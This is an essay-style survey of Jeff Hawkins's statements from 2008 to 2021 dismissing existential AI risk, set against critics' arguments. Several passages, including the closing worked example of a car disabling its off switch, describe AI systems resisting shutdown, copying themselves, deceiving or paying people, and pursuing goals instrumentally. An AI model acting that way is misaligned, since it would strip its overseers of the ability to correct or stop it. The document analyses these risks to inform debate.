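# Jeff Hawkins's Public Statements on AI Risk

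## Who Jeff Hawkins is and the theory behind his view of AI risk

Jeff Hawkins (born 1957) is an American engineer and entrepreneur who became known for hand-held computers and has since worked mainly on a theory of the brain. He earned a degree in electrical engineering from Cornell University in 1979 and joined Intel, where he tried and failed to get the chairman, Gordon Moore, to start a research group on neurology and AI, as CIO Insight reported in *Emerging Tech* (2006). According to Dementia Researcher, his interest in brain theory began with a 1979 article by Francis Crick in *Scientific American*. He founded Palm in 1992, co-founded Handspring in 1998, and designed the PalmPilot and the Treo smartphone. In 2002 he set up the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, which he directed for three years and which is now at the University of California, Berkeley. His first book on the brain, *On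 Intelligence*, written with Sandra Blakeslee, came out in 2004. In 2005 he founded Numenta, a company that tries to build machine intelligence on the brain's principles, and in 2021 he published *A Thousand Brains*. He is now affiliated with the Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit research organisation in California.

Since at least 2008, Hawkins has also argued publicly that intelligent machines will not threaten human existence of their own accord. He bases this view much more on a theory of what the brain does than on any forecast about AI, and his argument is hard to follow without the theory.

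### The neocortex and the old brain

Hawkins divides the brain into the neocortex and the "old brain". The neocortex is the wrinkled outer sheet, about two and a half millimetres thick and the size of a dinner napkin, and it makes up about 70 per cent of the human brain by volume. He calls it the organ of intelligence, which people use to see, hear, speak and think. The old brain is everything else, so named because parts of it are older in evolution. It controls breathing, heart rate, eating, sex and the emotions. In *Jeff Hawkins*, a 2021 podcast interview with Guy Kawasaki, he explained that the neocortex cannot move a muscle by itself and has to act through the older parts, which can override it. For example, people can decide to hold their breath, but only until the old brain takes over.

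The Thousand Brains Theory holds that the neocortex builds a model of the world. The neocortex's working unit is the cortical column, a cluster of neurons roughly half a millimetre across, and Hawkins estimates that a human brain has about 150,000 of them. According to the theory, every column learns models of whole objects by combining what it senses with how its sensor moves. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) describes how this works for a column that receives input from a fingertip. As the finger slides over an object, one layer of cells tracks the finger's location on the object. A second layer registers what the finger feels there, such as an edge or a curve, and links it to that location. A third combines these pairs into a stable representation of the whole object. Thousands of columns do this at once for the same coffee cup, some by touch and some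 by sight, and they identify it by a kind of vote. The vote saves time because linked columns can identify an object from very little input, sometimes a single touch, whereas a column working alone has to move its sensor several times, according to the summary of the theory in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (2026).

Hawkins took the idea that all columns work alike from the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle. As evidence, he likes to cite an experiment in which researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to a region that normally handles hearing, and the region came to process vision. The idea matters for AI risk because, if one repeated circuit handles vision, touch, language and mathematics, engineers can copy that circuit and leave out the machinery for hunger, fear and status.

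Neuroscientists have reasons to dislike the two-part picture. Reptiles and birds have a structure, the pallium, that is closely related to the mammalian neocortex, so the "new" brain is less new than its name suggests, and Hawkins concedes that the phrase "reptilian brain" has gone out of favour. Older structures also take part in thinking. Hawkins and colleagues now propose that one of them, the thalamus, plays a central role by converting sensory input from the body's frame of reference to the object's. But the argument about risk depends only on the machinery that learns being separable from the machinery that sets goals, and that weaker claim holds up against most of the criticism.

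In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins uses an imagined conversation to illustrate how the neocortex does all the planning while the old brain supplies all the motives. The old brain signals hunger. The neocortex offers two routes to food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live, and attaches no value to either. The old brain associates tigers with danger and rejects the field.

### The argument in steps

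From this picture Hawkins draws his conclusion about machines:

1. *Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world.* Hawkins judges a machine by how it works and not by what it can do. A coffee maker contains a real computer even though the computer does very little; in the same way a mouse is intelligent, and a program that beats the best human players at Go is not.
2. *A model has no wants.* His standard comparison is with a map. A general can use it to wage war and a merchant can use it to trade, and the map has no preference between them.
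3. *Wants come from evolution or from designers.* Natural selection favoured whatever helped genes to replicate, and the old brain carries the drives that resulted. A machine has no such ancestry, so it has drives only if somebody builds them in.
4. *So an intelligent machine wants only what its makers give it.* It will not wake up one day, notice that it is a servant and rebel.

Hawkins's argument works well against the film version of the danger, in which a machine becomes clever and then resents its owners, because learning a model does not by itself produce resentment. He also grants that people could misuse intelligent machines, as they can put a computer in a missile, and he thinks the remedy lies with the people. He is less persuasive when he adds, as he did to Kawasaki, that the steam engine and the computer raised the same fears and turned out not to threaten humanity. This assumes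 that intelligent machines resemble computers in the relevant way, which is the point in dispute.

Many people who worry about AI agree with Hawkins that intelligence brings no drives of its own and that designers supply the goals, but they dispute that a machine will pursue only those goals. They cite instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping their goals as they are. Writers on the subject usually credit it to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, uses the example of a robot whose single goal is to fetch coffee. Even though nobody has given it a wish to survive, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. If that is right, a machine can pursue aims that no designer gave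 it, even without an old brain.

One weakness of the map comparison is that a map is static, while a column in Hawkins's theory learns by moving its sensor. As far as anyone knows, every column has an output that drives movement. An artificial neocortex would therefore have to act to learn, and something would have to choose its actions. Needing to act is far from having a will to live, but it means that "just a model" describes the finished product better than the system that produces it.

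Hawkins is also not quite consistent about how much motivation machines will have. In the book, he accepts that useful robots need some, because nobody would want to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying in the sun. He told Kawasaki that giving machines their own drives would be "really hard to do" and that no one was doing it. Perhaps he means humanlike drives in the interview and only task goals in the book. The difference matters little for instrumental convergence, since a task goal is enough to produce it.

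The definition of intelligence in the first step also limits what the argument covers. In 2021 Hawkins held that no existing machine worked on the principles he requires, or came close. His reasoning is about machines with an artificial neocortex, so it does not automatically apply to systems built and trained in other ways.

### The chapter on existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Hawkins mostly uses the term to mean extinction, while Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) uses it for a range of risks "from loss of control to extinction". An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. Stephen Hawking feared a similar process, in which an AI would "redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate". *How We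 Learn to Stop Worrying and Love the Bots* (2015) quotes this warning and contrasts it with the optimism of Hawkins and others.

Hawkins devotes one chapter of *A Thousand Brains* to the subject, "The Existential Risks of Machine Intelligence", which is about ten pages long. He complains that people who raise the alarm argue "without any understanding of what intelligence is". He argues against the intelligence explosion on the grounds that learning takes time, that knowledge of the world keeps changing and growing, and that no machine could outdo people at everything they do. He also addresses goal misalignment, the worry that a machine will pursue a harmful goal and let nobody stop it. He argues that this would require two improbable things. The machine would have to accept its first instruction and ignore all later ones, and he sees no reason why anyone would design it that way. It would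 also have to control most of the world's communications, production and transport, or else resort to blackmail, for instance with nuclear weapons. He notes that societies already guard against human blackmailers by requiring several people to launch a missile, and he says engineers will add safeguards to machines too, much as a modern car brakes for an obstacle whatever the driver does. He does worry about self-replication, a system's making working copies of itself without human help, and rates it as a far greater threat to humanity than machine intelligence.

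In online notes also titled *A Thousand Brains*, an anonymous reader identifies a weakness in Hawkins's reply about the intelligence explosion. The reader argues that a machine could surpass humans without beating them in every field. It would only need to learn much faster than they do in general, and could skip exotic languages and trivia. This objection seems right. Slow learning is a good reason to doubt that an explosion could happen in an afternoon, but a much weaker reason to doubt one that takes ten years.

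Hawkins responds to misalignment by asking why anyone would design a machine to ignore its second instruction, but this doesn't account for Russell's robot. The robot on its way to get coffee has a reason to ignore a request for tea, even though nobody designed that reason in. Self-replication, for which Hawkins makes an exception, is also less separate from intelligence than he suggests, because a machine with almost any long-running goal is more likely to reach it if there are spare copies of the machine. If instrumental convergence holds, the misalignment he dismisses can lead to the self-replication he takes seriously.

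The book also has a chapter on the existential risks of *human* intelligence, which he plainly thinks are worse. Speaking to Kawasaki, he named climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as examples.

### The statements outside the book

Hawkins treats the book as his full answer. He urged Kawasaki's listeners to read its arguments. In *'AI will not destroy humanity'*, an interview for the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, Sima Linwei asked him whether AI threatened human survival. He said no and referred to the book for his reasons. The chapter is therefore a sensible baseline for comparing his other statements.

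Those other statements differ in what they can show. An essay, such as the one he wrote for the technology site Recode in 2015, gives his considered position, because he had time to choose his words and which objections to answer. It cannot show how he would answer an objection he left out. Prepared remarks have the same limit, and they are often reported second hand. His comments at a Silicon Valley event in December 2014 are known from a few lines in the trade publication EE Times, which the blog post *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014) reproduces.

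Interviews test Hawkins's position on AI risk only when the interviewer presses him, and several did not. Kawasaki asked whether success at Numenta might bring about what Elon Musk fears, and when Hawkins said "No, it won't", Kawasaki made a joke about Windows. Sima asked one question about human survival and moved on to jobs. Siemens' *The next AI legend?* describes Hawkins's interview at MIT Technology Review's EmTech event in 2021. Its author, Thomas Dewey, who was in the audience and admired Hawkins, paraphrases his remarks on risk and quotes him only near the end, on passing human knowledge to machines. The investment firm Deepwater recorded a podcast with a segment on why fear of AI is irrational. Lex Fridman and Sam Harris questioned Hawkins harder, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins* episode of 2019 and its 2021 sequel, and in Harris (2021), *The Future of Intelligence*. The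 outline of the second Lex Fridman Podcast episode lists a segment of about twelve minutes on "Sam Harris and existential risk of AI". A later interview, The Trajectory's *Jeff Hawkins*, starts instead with the question of what kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad human-level abilities, ought to outlive humanity.

The table lists the main statements from 2014 on.

| Date | Kind | Occasion | Subject or claim |
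|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Prepared remarks | Silicon Valley event, in *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* | AI is not inherently dangerous; the ability to self-replicate is |
| 2015 | Essay | Recode | Machine intelligence is not an existential threat |
| Undated, about a decade after *On Intelligence* | Interview | Deepwater | Why fear of AI is irrational |
| 2019 | Interview | Lex Fridman Podcast, first episode | Brain theory and the fear of AI |
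| 2021 | Interview | Kawasaki | Intelligence brings no drives; the map comparison |
| July 2021 | Interview | Harris | The alignment problem; bad outcomes versus existential risk |
| 2021 | Interview | Lex Fridman Podcast, second episode | Reply to Harris on existential risk |
| September 2021 | Interview | EmTech, in Siemens | Intelligent machines will not evolve on their own or self-replicate |
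| Undated, after ChatGPT | Interview | Sima | No "direct existential risk"; misinformation and warfare are real problems |
| Undated, after the 2021 book | Interview | The Trajectory | An AGI that preserves human knowledge |

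## Essays and prepared remarks before the book, 2008 to 2018

### The 2008 statement on the singularity

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran a special report on the singularity, a supposed point after which machines more intelligent than people improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee the result. The argument for it goes back to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good, which Awret quotes in *Introduction*. Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, he wrote, making the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

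The magazine's report *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008) included short statements from Hawkins and several other technologists. Hawkins wrote that if the singularity meant machines designing machines until intelligence grew exponentially in a short time, "it will never happen". He argued that intelligence is "largely defined by experience and training", so a larger brain or a better algorithm is not enough, and that exponential growth always meets limits because it uses up matter, energy and time exponentially.

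Hawkins expected machines to overtake people, to be creative and use language, and in some cases to be self-aware. He thought that machines more intelligent than humans "might happen quickly". This set him apart from most of the other sceptics in the same report. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to believe in a coming singularity, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that it would come within a couple of centuries, and Gordon Moore, Hawkins's old chairman at Intel, thought it unlikely for a long time. Because Hawkins could not treat the danger as remote, as they could, he has always needed an argument that such machines would be safe once they existed.

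His point about resources is correct, but it proves less than he wanted. Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, a student web page that cites Hawkins, makes the same point with the S-curve, or logistic curve. World population, for instance, grew explosively and then slowed. In its simplest form the curve follows the equation

growth per year = r × I × (1 − I/K)

where I is the present level of capability, r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. While I is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. As I approaches K, growth stops. Hawkins's argument shows that K is finite. It does not show where K is, and the risk depends on that. If the ceiling were a thousand times the human level, machines would pass people while still growing at 99.9 per cent of the full exponential rate. A human brain runs on about twenty watts and has to fit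 inside a skull, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the ceiling were just above it.

According to the student page, Hawkins also said that believers in the singularity have a naive idea of intelligence, and he predicted, "There will be no single godlike intelligent machine." He expected intelligent machines, like computers, to come in many shapes and sizes for many kinds of problem. This is a reasonable objection to stories in which one machine takes over the world, but a weaker objection to the worry about AI in general, because many machines running the same software could have the same faulty goal.

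### The 2014 forecast

In December 2014 Hawkins told the SVForum iHuman conference in San Mateo, California, that "we're going to finish this off in less than five years". It is not quite clear what he meant by "this". The EE Times summary in *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* connects the remark to understanding how the neocortex works. 33rd Square's *Jeff Hawkins Makes A Bold AI Claim* (2014) presents it as a claim that Numenta would build the first computers able to think and reason on their own. Gospel Herald's *Palm Computing and Numenta Founder Jeff Hawkins Says True Machine Intelligence Now* does the same, but the two articles share whole paragraphs, so they are not independent accounts.

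The forecast failed on the second reading, because Numenta had built no such computer by the end of 2019, when the five years ended. Its first commercial product, Grok, announced in the year of the talk, monitored servers on Amazon's cloud for changes in behaviour. In a later podcast, Life With Machines' *AI Isn't Intelligent*, Hawkins still said that true intelligence would come only after people worked out how the brain works. Within about a decade, other companies did build computers that solve hard reasoning problems, but they used methods that Hawkins does not count as intelligence.

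He did better on the first reading, because he and his colleagues developed the Thousand Brains Theory between 2017 and 2019, within the five years. But their explanation of the neocortex was not complete, since they were still adding a new role for the thalamus in 2025.

Hawkins is confident that intelligent machines will be harmless because he is confident that he knows what the neocortex does and what other parts of the brain do. In 2014 he overestimated how close he was to a full account of the neocortex, which is a reason to be less certain than he was that a neocortex has no drives. That claim could still be right even if working out the details took another thirty years.

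At the same conference he said that many smart people thought machine intelligence really dangerous, "but I think they are wrong". He was "far more worried about people in some lab making a new virus". Both news reports present this as a remark about computer viruses, but he probably meant biological ones, since he mentioned a lab and in 2021 named engineered viruses among the threats that humans pose to themselves. That reading also fits the distinction he drew that day between AI, which he called not inherently dangerous, and self-replication, which he called dangerous. A biological virus has no intelligence but can kill millions because it copies itself.

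Another speaker, the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, told the audience that it was "silly" to think evolution ends with humans. He suggested that people really want to avoid competing with something smarter in their own lifetimes. Hawkins would answer that a machine without drives has no reason to compete.

### The 2015 essay and the reply to it

Hawkins made his case in an essay for the technology site Recode, "The Terminator Is Not Coming. The Future Will Thank Us", published on 2 March 2015, according to *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of objections to concerns about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out the argument for concern at length in his book *Superintelligence*, published in September 2014, and several famous people had since raised the alarm. In October, Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was like "summoning the demon". Stephen Hawking warned about AI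 redesigning itself in a television interview on 2 December, which Bishop quotes. Bill Gates also expressed concern in January 2015.

Hawkins thought intelligent machines were close but denied that they posed an existential threat. The psychologist Gary Marcus also wanted to calm the discussion, but in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet* (2014) he granted that Musk and Hawking had a point and put the existential threat many decades off. He was more concerned about how much power people were already handing to automated systems.

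Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, until 2015, wrote a reply to Hawkins. His index of such replies, *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (2015), lists four points of dispute: self-replication, anthropomorphic AI, the intelligence explosion and timelines. He was probably answering the Recode essay, Hawkins's most considered statement in the months after *Superintelligence* was published. The index does not identify the piece, but it covers only comments published after that book.

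*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a version of the self-replication argument that appears to come from the essay. The quoted version begins with the claim that intelligence does not in itself lead to self-replication. It then considers an intelligent machine that could copy itself through a computer network: "It could cause great harm, but it couldn't kill all humans."

The opening claim is true but incomplete. A computer worm copies itself efficiently without understanding anything, and a capable program may never copy itself. But the survey's answer is that a machine might copy itself because copies serve its goal, which is an example of instrumental convergence.

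The limit on damage is the more important part, because it bears on whether copying software counts as self-replication. Software is easy to copy, so if a copied program counts, every AI system with access to its own files and a spare computer is close to having the property that Hawkins called dangerous in 2014. The passage suggests that he would accept this but deny that the result could be fatal to humanity.

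A good argument for his side is that programs depend on people. A biological virus finds everything it needs in its hosts' bodies, but a program needs computers, and people make the chips, run the power stations and replace the broken parts. A program that killed everybody would soon stop running. Large AI systems also need expensive hardware, so they cannot hide on any household computer as a worm can. On this view, machines could do without people only if they could reproduce the factories as well as the software, a kind of self-replication that Hawkins spelled out in 2021.

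Hawkins's argument for this limit is weak because he considers copying and intelligence separately. Defenders can stop a worm by closing the security hole it uses, because every copy does the same few things. An intelligent program could look for another hole. It could also earn money, deceive people or hire them, and the harm could extend beyond the network. People might keep the power stations running for it because they didn't know what it was doing or because it paid them. This doesn't prove that such a program could cause extinction, but it does show that the limit on what a worm can do is a poor guide to what an intelligent program could do.

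The phrase "kill all humans" also covers only extinction. Under the wider definition of existential catastrophe, a group of programs that nobody could remove, and that permanently took important decisions away from people, would qualify even if nobody died.

AI developers have since treated programs that copy themselves as dangerous in their own right. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reports that existing systems can already copy themselves, and notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all put self-replication at the highest level in their risk guidelines.

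The charge that people fear AI because they imagine machines with human desires was a fair criticism of much newspaper coverage in 2015, which often came with a picture of the Terminator. But it does not answer the argument about instrumental convergence that Omohundro had set out in 2008. It also does not answer the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned that a machine pursuing some other aim would harm people out of indifference, because nothing in its goals gave them any weight. That warning applies to the kind of machine Hawkins promises, which has no drives beyond its task.

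### Whether learning from experience prevents an explosion

The third point in Muehlhauser's index, the intelligence explosion, draws on Hawkins's 2008 claim that intelligence comes from experience and training. The argument is that an artificial neocortex running a thousand times faster than a human one would still start out knowing nothing. To learn chemistry, it would have to learn what chemists already know, and to go further it would have to run experiments. Faster thinking would not speed up the processes being studied, such as cell division. By the same reasoning, a machine that designed a better machine would only have produced another one that had to learn from the start.

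Part of this is right, and simple arithmetic shows how much. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for the gain from speeding up one part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Here f is the share of the work that cannot be sped up, and s is the speed-up of the rest. If thinking becomes a thousand times faster but half of all research time is spent waiting for physical processes, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If a tenth is spent waiting, it goes almost ten times as fast. Hawkins is therefore right that fast thinking alone does not lead to unlimited progress. But a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year, and most people would call that an explosion.

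The share of waiting time, f, can also change. Drug researchers already use simulations of protein folding to choose which experiments are worth doing, and a better thinker would waste fewer experiments. Simulation reduces f, although someone must first collect the data that make it accurate.

Copying weakens Hawkins's argument further. Each human expert takes twenty years to train, but a machine has to learn a subject only once, because its makers can copy what it has learned into a thousand others. The copies can then study different things and pool the results. The new machine in Hawkins's argument is a beginner only if its designers cannot transfer knowledge from the old one. That may be hard when the two have very different designs, but the new machine could at least learn from everything its predecessor had written down.

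The most serious objection is that an intelligence explosion requires fast progress in building AI, not in biology or geology, and most AI experiments consist of running programs on computers. The physical world still slows this work, because training runs take weeks and chip factories take years. Hawkins's 2008 remark about matter, energy and time fits this case better than his remark about experience, because the number of available chips limits how fast AI can improve AI. How tight that limit is depends on facts about AI research, which a theory of the neocortex cannot provide. Nobody had those facts in 2015, but evidence from 2026 has begun to supply them.

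Some people who took the danger seriously also disliked the idea of a chain reaction. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich made fun of the idea that researchers work with a kind of "Smartonium" that explodes when enough of it is in one place, though he still thought it worth discussing how to prevent an intelligence explosion. Hawkins's arguments work well against this kind of chain reaction but do little against a slower process in which people give AI systems more and more of the work of improving AI.

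The last of the four points, timelines, is awkward for Hawkins. A sceptic who thinks human-level machines are a century away can say there is plenty of time to make them safe, but Hawkins had promised to finish in less than five years only three months before the essay came out. His forecast was wrong, but if it had been right, hardly any time would have remained to discover a mistake in his reasoning about drives.

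### Two interviews after the essay

In Recode's *Donna Dubinsky and Jeff Hawkins, co-founders, Numenta* (2016), Hawkins and his co-founder Donna Dubinsky repeated to the journalist Kara Swisher the case that people should not fear a machine takeover. They also said that everything that makes people human, "from language to art to engineering", comes from one learning algorithm, which Numenta hoped to give to a machine. This claim is hard to reconcile with Hawkins's rejection of the intelligence explosion. Good's argument requires only that intelligence can design machines. If engineering comes from the same algorithm as everything else, a machine with that algorithm can learn to engineer machines, and Hawkins can argue only that the speed of learning and limits on resources would hold the process back.

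The Deepwater podcast is undated, but the firm, then called Loup Ventures, opened in 2017, so the conversation took place after Swisher's. Little more than two minutes of it concern AI as an existential threat. The new element is consciousness, which Hawkins discussed just before he turned to the fear of AI. According to the firm's summary, he called intelligence and consciousness "co-dependent" because consciousness lets the brain recall the particular memories it needs for a decision. Hawkins cannot argue, as some critics of AI risk do, that machines are safe because they will never be conscious, since he had already predicted in 2008 that some machines would be self-aware. He does not need that argument, because on his theory a machine could be aware of itself without wanting anything.

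## Interviews in which hosts disputed his view, 2019 to 2021

### The first Fridman interview, 2019

Podcast host Lex Fridman first interviewed Hawkins in 2019, two years before *A Thousand Brains* came out. He asked how far away "solving intelligence" was. Hawkins said that at meetings of the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, he used to ask about 35 visiting scientists how long it would take to understand the neocortex. Most said 50 to 100 years, a few said 500, and some said never. Hawkins thought they were wrong because science progresses in jumps, and he believed he had already made the important one.

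In that Lex Fridman Podcast episode, Hawkins said brain-like general AI was less than 20 years away if he could spend the next five years convincing other scientists that his ideas were right, and machine learning researchers that they mattered. If he failed, or if the ideas were wrong, he didn't know how long it would take, though he added that "it's not 50 years". He also compared the timescale to the spread of electric cars, so he may have been thinking partly of how long a field takes to accept a new idea. He was more careful than in 2014, when he had promised to finish in five years. The conditions were not met, since five years later the leading AI companies were building large language models, which do not use cortical columns.

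When asked about the existential threats that Elon Musk and Sam Harris feared, Hawkins said he was "not worried about existential threats at all". He did worry about privacy, false beliefs and intelligent weapons, but he saw them as the kind of threats people always face and have to deal with. He said the arguments for existential risk "all sound hollow" because the people making them did not know what intelligence was.

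Fridman brought up superintelligence, and the two turned to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a machine that pursues its goal of making paperclips by turning everything it can reach, including people, into them. Hawkins replied that the world already contains things that would turn everything into copies of themselves, namely bacteria. They keep changing to get around human defences and have killed huge numbers of people. He thought adding intelligence to such a thing would make it less of a threat, because intelligence would limit where it could go and what it could do.

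He presumably meant that an intelligent machine needs bulky hardware, while a bacterium is invisible and can live almost anywhere. That is a real advantage for the bacterium. But bacteria cannot work out what their opponents will do next, even though they adapt through chance mutations and genes they pick up from one another. That has helped people beat many of them with soap, sewers and antibiotics. An opponent that could plan ahead would be harder to beat, even if it needed a building full of computers.

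Fridman did not press the point. He said he shared Hawkins's faith that engineers would leave out the dangerous parts, and that few people are both evil and competent enough to cause a catastrophe. Hawkins advised engineers to "just stick to the neocortex" and make nothing humanlike, emotional or able to replicate.

### The argument with Sam Harris, July 2021

Harris, an American writer and podcast host, has warned about AI for years and was much less willing to agree. His interview with Hawkins appeared on 9 July 2021. The free recording ends just as the disagreement begins, as a listener complained on Numenta's forum, and only subscribers can hear the rest. *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a listener's account, describes the argument and quotes some of Hawkins's answers.

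According to this account, Harris "pounded away" at Hawkins, arguing that people will build machines that think many times faster than they do, so fast that even the builders will not understand what is going on inside. Harris argued that so much complexity must create countless ways to stumble into danger despite everyone's best efforts. The two also discussed what Harris calls the "alignment problem", the problem of making a machine's goals match what people want.

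Speed, opacity and misaligned goals are much more worrying together than separately. People don't worry that a pocket calculator is faster than any accountant. If people can see and correct the mistake, a machine with a slightly wrong goal is only a nuisance. But if the machine is also opaque, they may not see the mistake, and if it is also fast, it may have acted on the mistake before they look.

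Hawkins agreed there was risk but denied that it was existential. He said worried people "conflate" intelligent machines with humans, and with how humans have treated animals and each other. He considered an intelligent machine more like a smart computer. He said people could put bad things into it, just as they could make bad cars, but "we don't do that."

*Nothing to worry about in AGI* questions this reassurance, pointing out that cultures always believe such things about themselves until their norms give way. The car example has a simpler problem. Manufacturers do make bad cars, and they recall millions of vehicles for faults nobody intended. A misaligned goal would be a fault of this kind. Recalls work because owners can take the car back to the garage, and Harris was worried about a machine that its owner could no longer take back for repair.

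Hawkins's answer also doesn't address the point about opacity. He may understand exactly how a cortical column learns without knowing what a machine with 150,000 of them has learned after a year of reading the internet. His own theory implies this, because he holds that the rules of learning are the same everywhere in the neocortex and all the variety comes from experience.

Near the end, Hawkins told Harris, "I do worry about it a lot", and said he didn't want to do something stupid. This sounds quite different from the 2019 interview, but the account leaves out some of his words, so it is hard to tell how much danger he was admitting.

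### The second Fridman interview, August 2021

A month later Hawkins returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman had heard about the disagreement and asked about it, and they discussed the dangers of intelligent machines for about twenty minutes. The episode's automatic transcripts do not name the speakers, but it is usually clear from context who is talking.

Fridman started by asking whether intelligent machines would need rights. Hawkins said no, because a machine could model the world deeply without caring whether it was on, off or in pieces. Fridman said this was "not 100% obvious". He pointed out that the Stoics thought keeping death in mind helps people get things done, so perhaps a machine with things to do would benefit from knowing that it could end. Hawkins gave his usual answer, that the wish to live comes from evolution, and used the example of a hummingbird in his garden, which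 also cares about its offspring.

He then returned to a concession from the book, that an artificial neocortex may be useless without some motivation, because it would just sit there. A map does nothing until people put it inside something. A complete machine would also need a physical or virtual body, goals, and a sense of what it should not do. He called how to build these in "a very interesting problem". So the map comparison, which he uses to show that intelligent machines are safe, describes only one component, which is harmless on its own but will not be sold that way.

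Hawkins explained his confidence by comparing himself to an engineer who designs a computer. The engineer knows that the computer cannot give itself another register (a small store in the processor that holds the numbers it is working on), whatever software it runs. Hawkins said he likewise knew what an artificial neocortex could and couldn't do, because he understood the mechanism and was going to build it.

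The comparison is accurate about hardware, but it is little reassurance about behaviour. Computer viruses, which Hawkins himself mentioned a few minutes later, have done billions of dollars of damage without adding registers to any computer. Software can also get round the limit by simulating a computer with any number of registers, as programmers do every day when they run virtual machines. And if engineers write the artificial neocortex as software, which is how Numenta has worked, its basic design is a file that a program with the right permissions can edit.

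When Fridman asked for his "intuition" about why there was no existential threat, Hawkins objected to the word. He said that Harris had used it too, and that he had immediately thought this was the cause of the problem. In Hawkins's view, Harris was relying on intuition, while he himself was talking about something he understood. He said people who lack that understanding imagine something like a human or an animal instead.

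Hawkins has a point, because knowing how a mechanism works is better than having a feeling about it, and many people do picture an angry robot. But in 2021 nobody had built the machine he was describing, so he too was predicting how an unfinished design would behave. He also knew about the neocortex, while the dispute is about the goals that people will attach to it. The argument from instrumental convergence follows from how planning works and does not rely on imagining anything human.

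Fridman disagreed with both men, arguing that an engineer can fully understand the algorithm that picks posts for Twitter and still fail to foresee what it does to a society when millions of people use it. He asked whether an artificial neocortex that "goes viral" could destroy the world. Hawkins said no, but he called AI "a dangerous technology" and said he was "totally worried about it". He said people could apply it badly or without understanding the consequences. He rejected only the idea that an AI system would create an existential risk on its own. Fridman added that humans are very good at surviving and would be hard to kill off. Hawkins went further, saying he did not think AI systems would ever try.

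Social media is a better example for Fridman's side than either of them said. A recommendation algorithm has no old brain and no desires in the human sense. Its designers chose its goal, which was roughly to keep people looking. The harm fell far short of extinction, but it came from how well the algorithm met that goal, by means its designers did not foresee.

### Self-replication and the factory

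Fridman suggested that companies would automate the building of robots because it would be efficient. Hawkins replied, "I think now you've hit on the right thing." He said that almost all the existential risks people can control involve self-replication, and that an engineered virus could wipe out humanity with "no intelligence required". He called intelligence "not risky at all" and said people confuse it with self-replication because humans are intelligent and have done so much damage. But humans also replicate, he said, and there are now seven or eight billion of them.

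Replication explains only part of the damage. Ants replicate too, and far outnumber people, but they have not changed the climate or hunted whales almost to extinction. Humans did these things because they could invent engines and harpoons. Since the harm took both intelligence and numbers, it is odd to call intelligence perfectly safe.

Fridman objected that the more intelligent machines become, the more tempting it will be to let them make more of themselves, because there is money in it. Hawkins answered that society should regulate this, as it has to regulate other profitable activities that do harm. He wanted constant vigilance about bad actors and said, "don't ever, ever create a self replicating system". He also expected intelligent machines to help people understand and reduce the risks they face, including climate change.

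Hawkins thought the danger from machines was remote. He doubted that a self-replicating factory was possible. It would have to mine its own materials, find its own energy and run the whole supply chain, and he said no one would do that in the next hundred years. Fridman mentioned Tesla's ambition to take in raw materials at one end of a factory and turn out finished cars at the other. Hawkins replied that many industries had wanted this for a long time, and that it wasn't self-replication, which requires that nothing else be involved, including humans.

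The strict definition makes the hundred-year forecast more plausible but leaves out some cases that matter. One of the two men, and the transcripts do not make clear which, added "unless somehow we're duped into it". This is a large exception because people might do the work for a system that paid or deceived them, as with the copying programs in Hawkins's 2015 essay.

The forecast is also hard to reconcile with Hawkins's other expectations. In 2019 he hoped for machines that would be super-mathematicians and super-physicists, possibly within 20 years. In 2021 he described sending a thousand or ten thousand intelligent machines to Mars as engineers, to build a habitat before people arrive. The time human engineers would need to build a self-replicating factory is a poor guide to how long it would take with that kind of help. Machines building a habitat from Martian materials would also already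 need much of what such a factory needs, since radio messages from Earth take between three and twenty-two minutes to arrive.

### The smart car and the off switch

Hawkins's favourite example in the August interview was a smart car. He said it would learn about the world and its owner's driving habits, but would not one day decide that it was tired of driving and had better things to do. Somebody would have to tell it what matters in driving. This is probably right, and it answers the fear that a machine will get bored, but it does not address the case of a car whose only goal is to complete the trip.

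Suppose engineers give the car one goal, to deliver a passenger to the airport, and it picks the plan most likely to succeed. It estimates a 95 per cent chance of arriving if it keeps running, and a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent. If it disables the switch, the chance is 95 per cent, so it disables the switch. The engineers did not give it a goal of surviving, and it has no reason to stay on once the passenger is at the airport.

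More generally, if p is the chance of success while the machine is running and q is the chance that someone will stop it, then

gain from preventing shutdown = p × q

The gain is positive whenever both numbers are above zero. Nothing in the formula is specific to airports, so the result is the same for fetching coffee, proving theorems or building on Mars. This is instrumental convergence, and similar reasoning applies to money, computing power and spare copies, which raise p for most goals.

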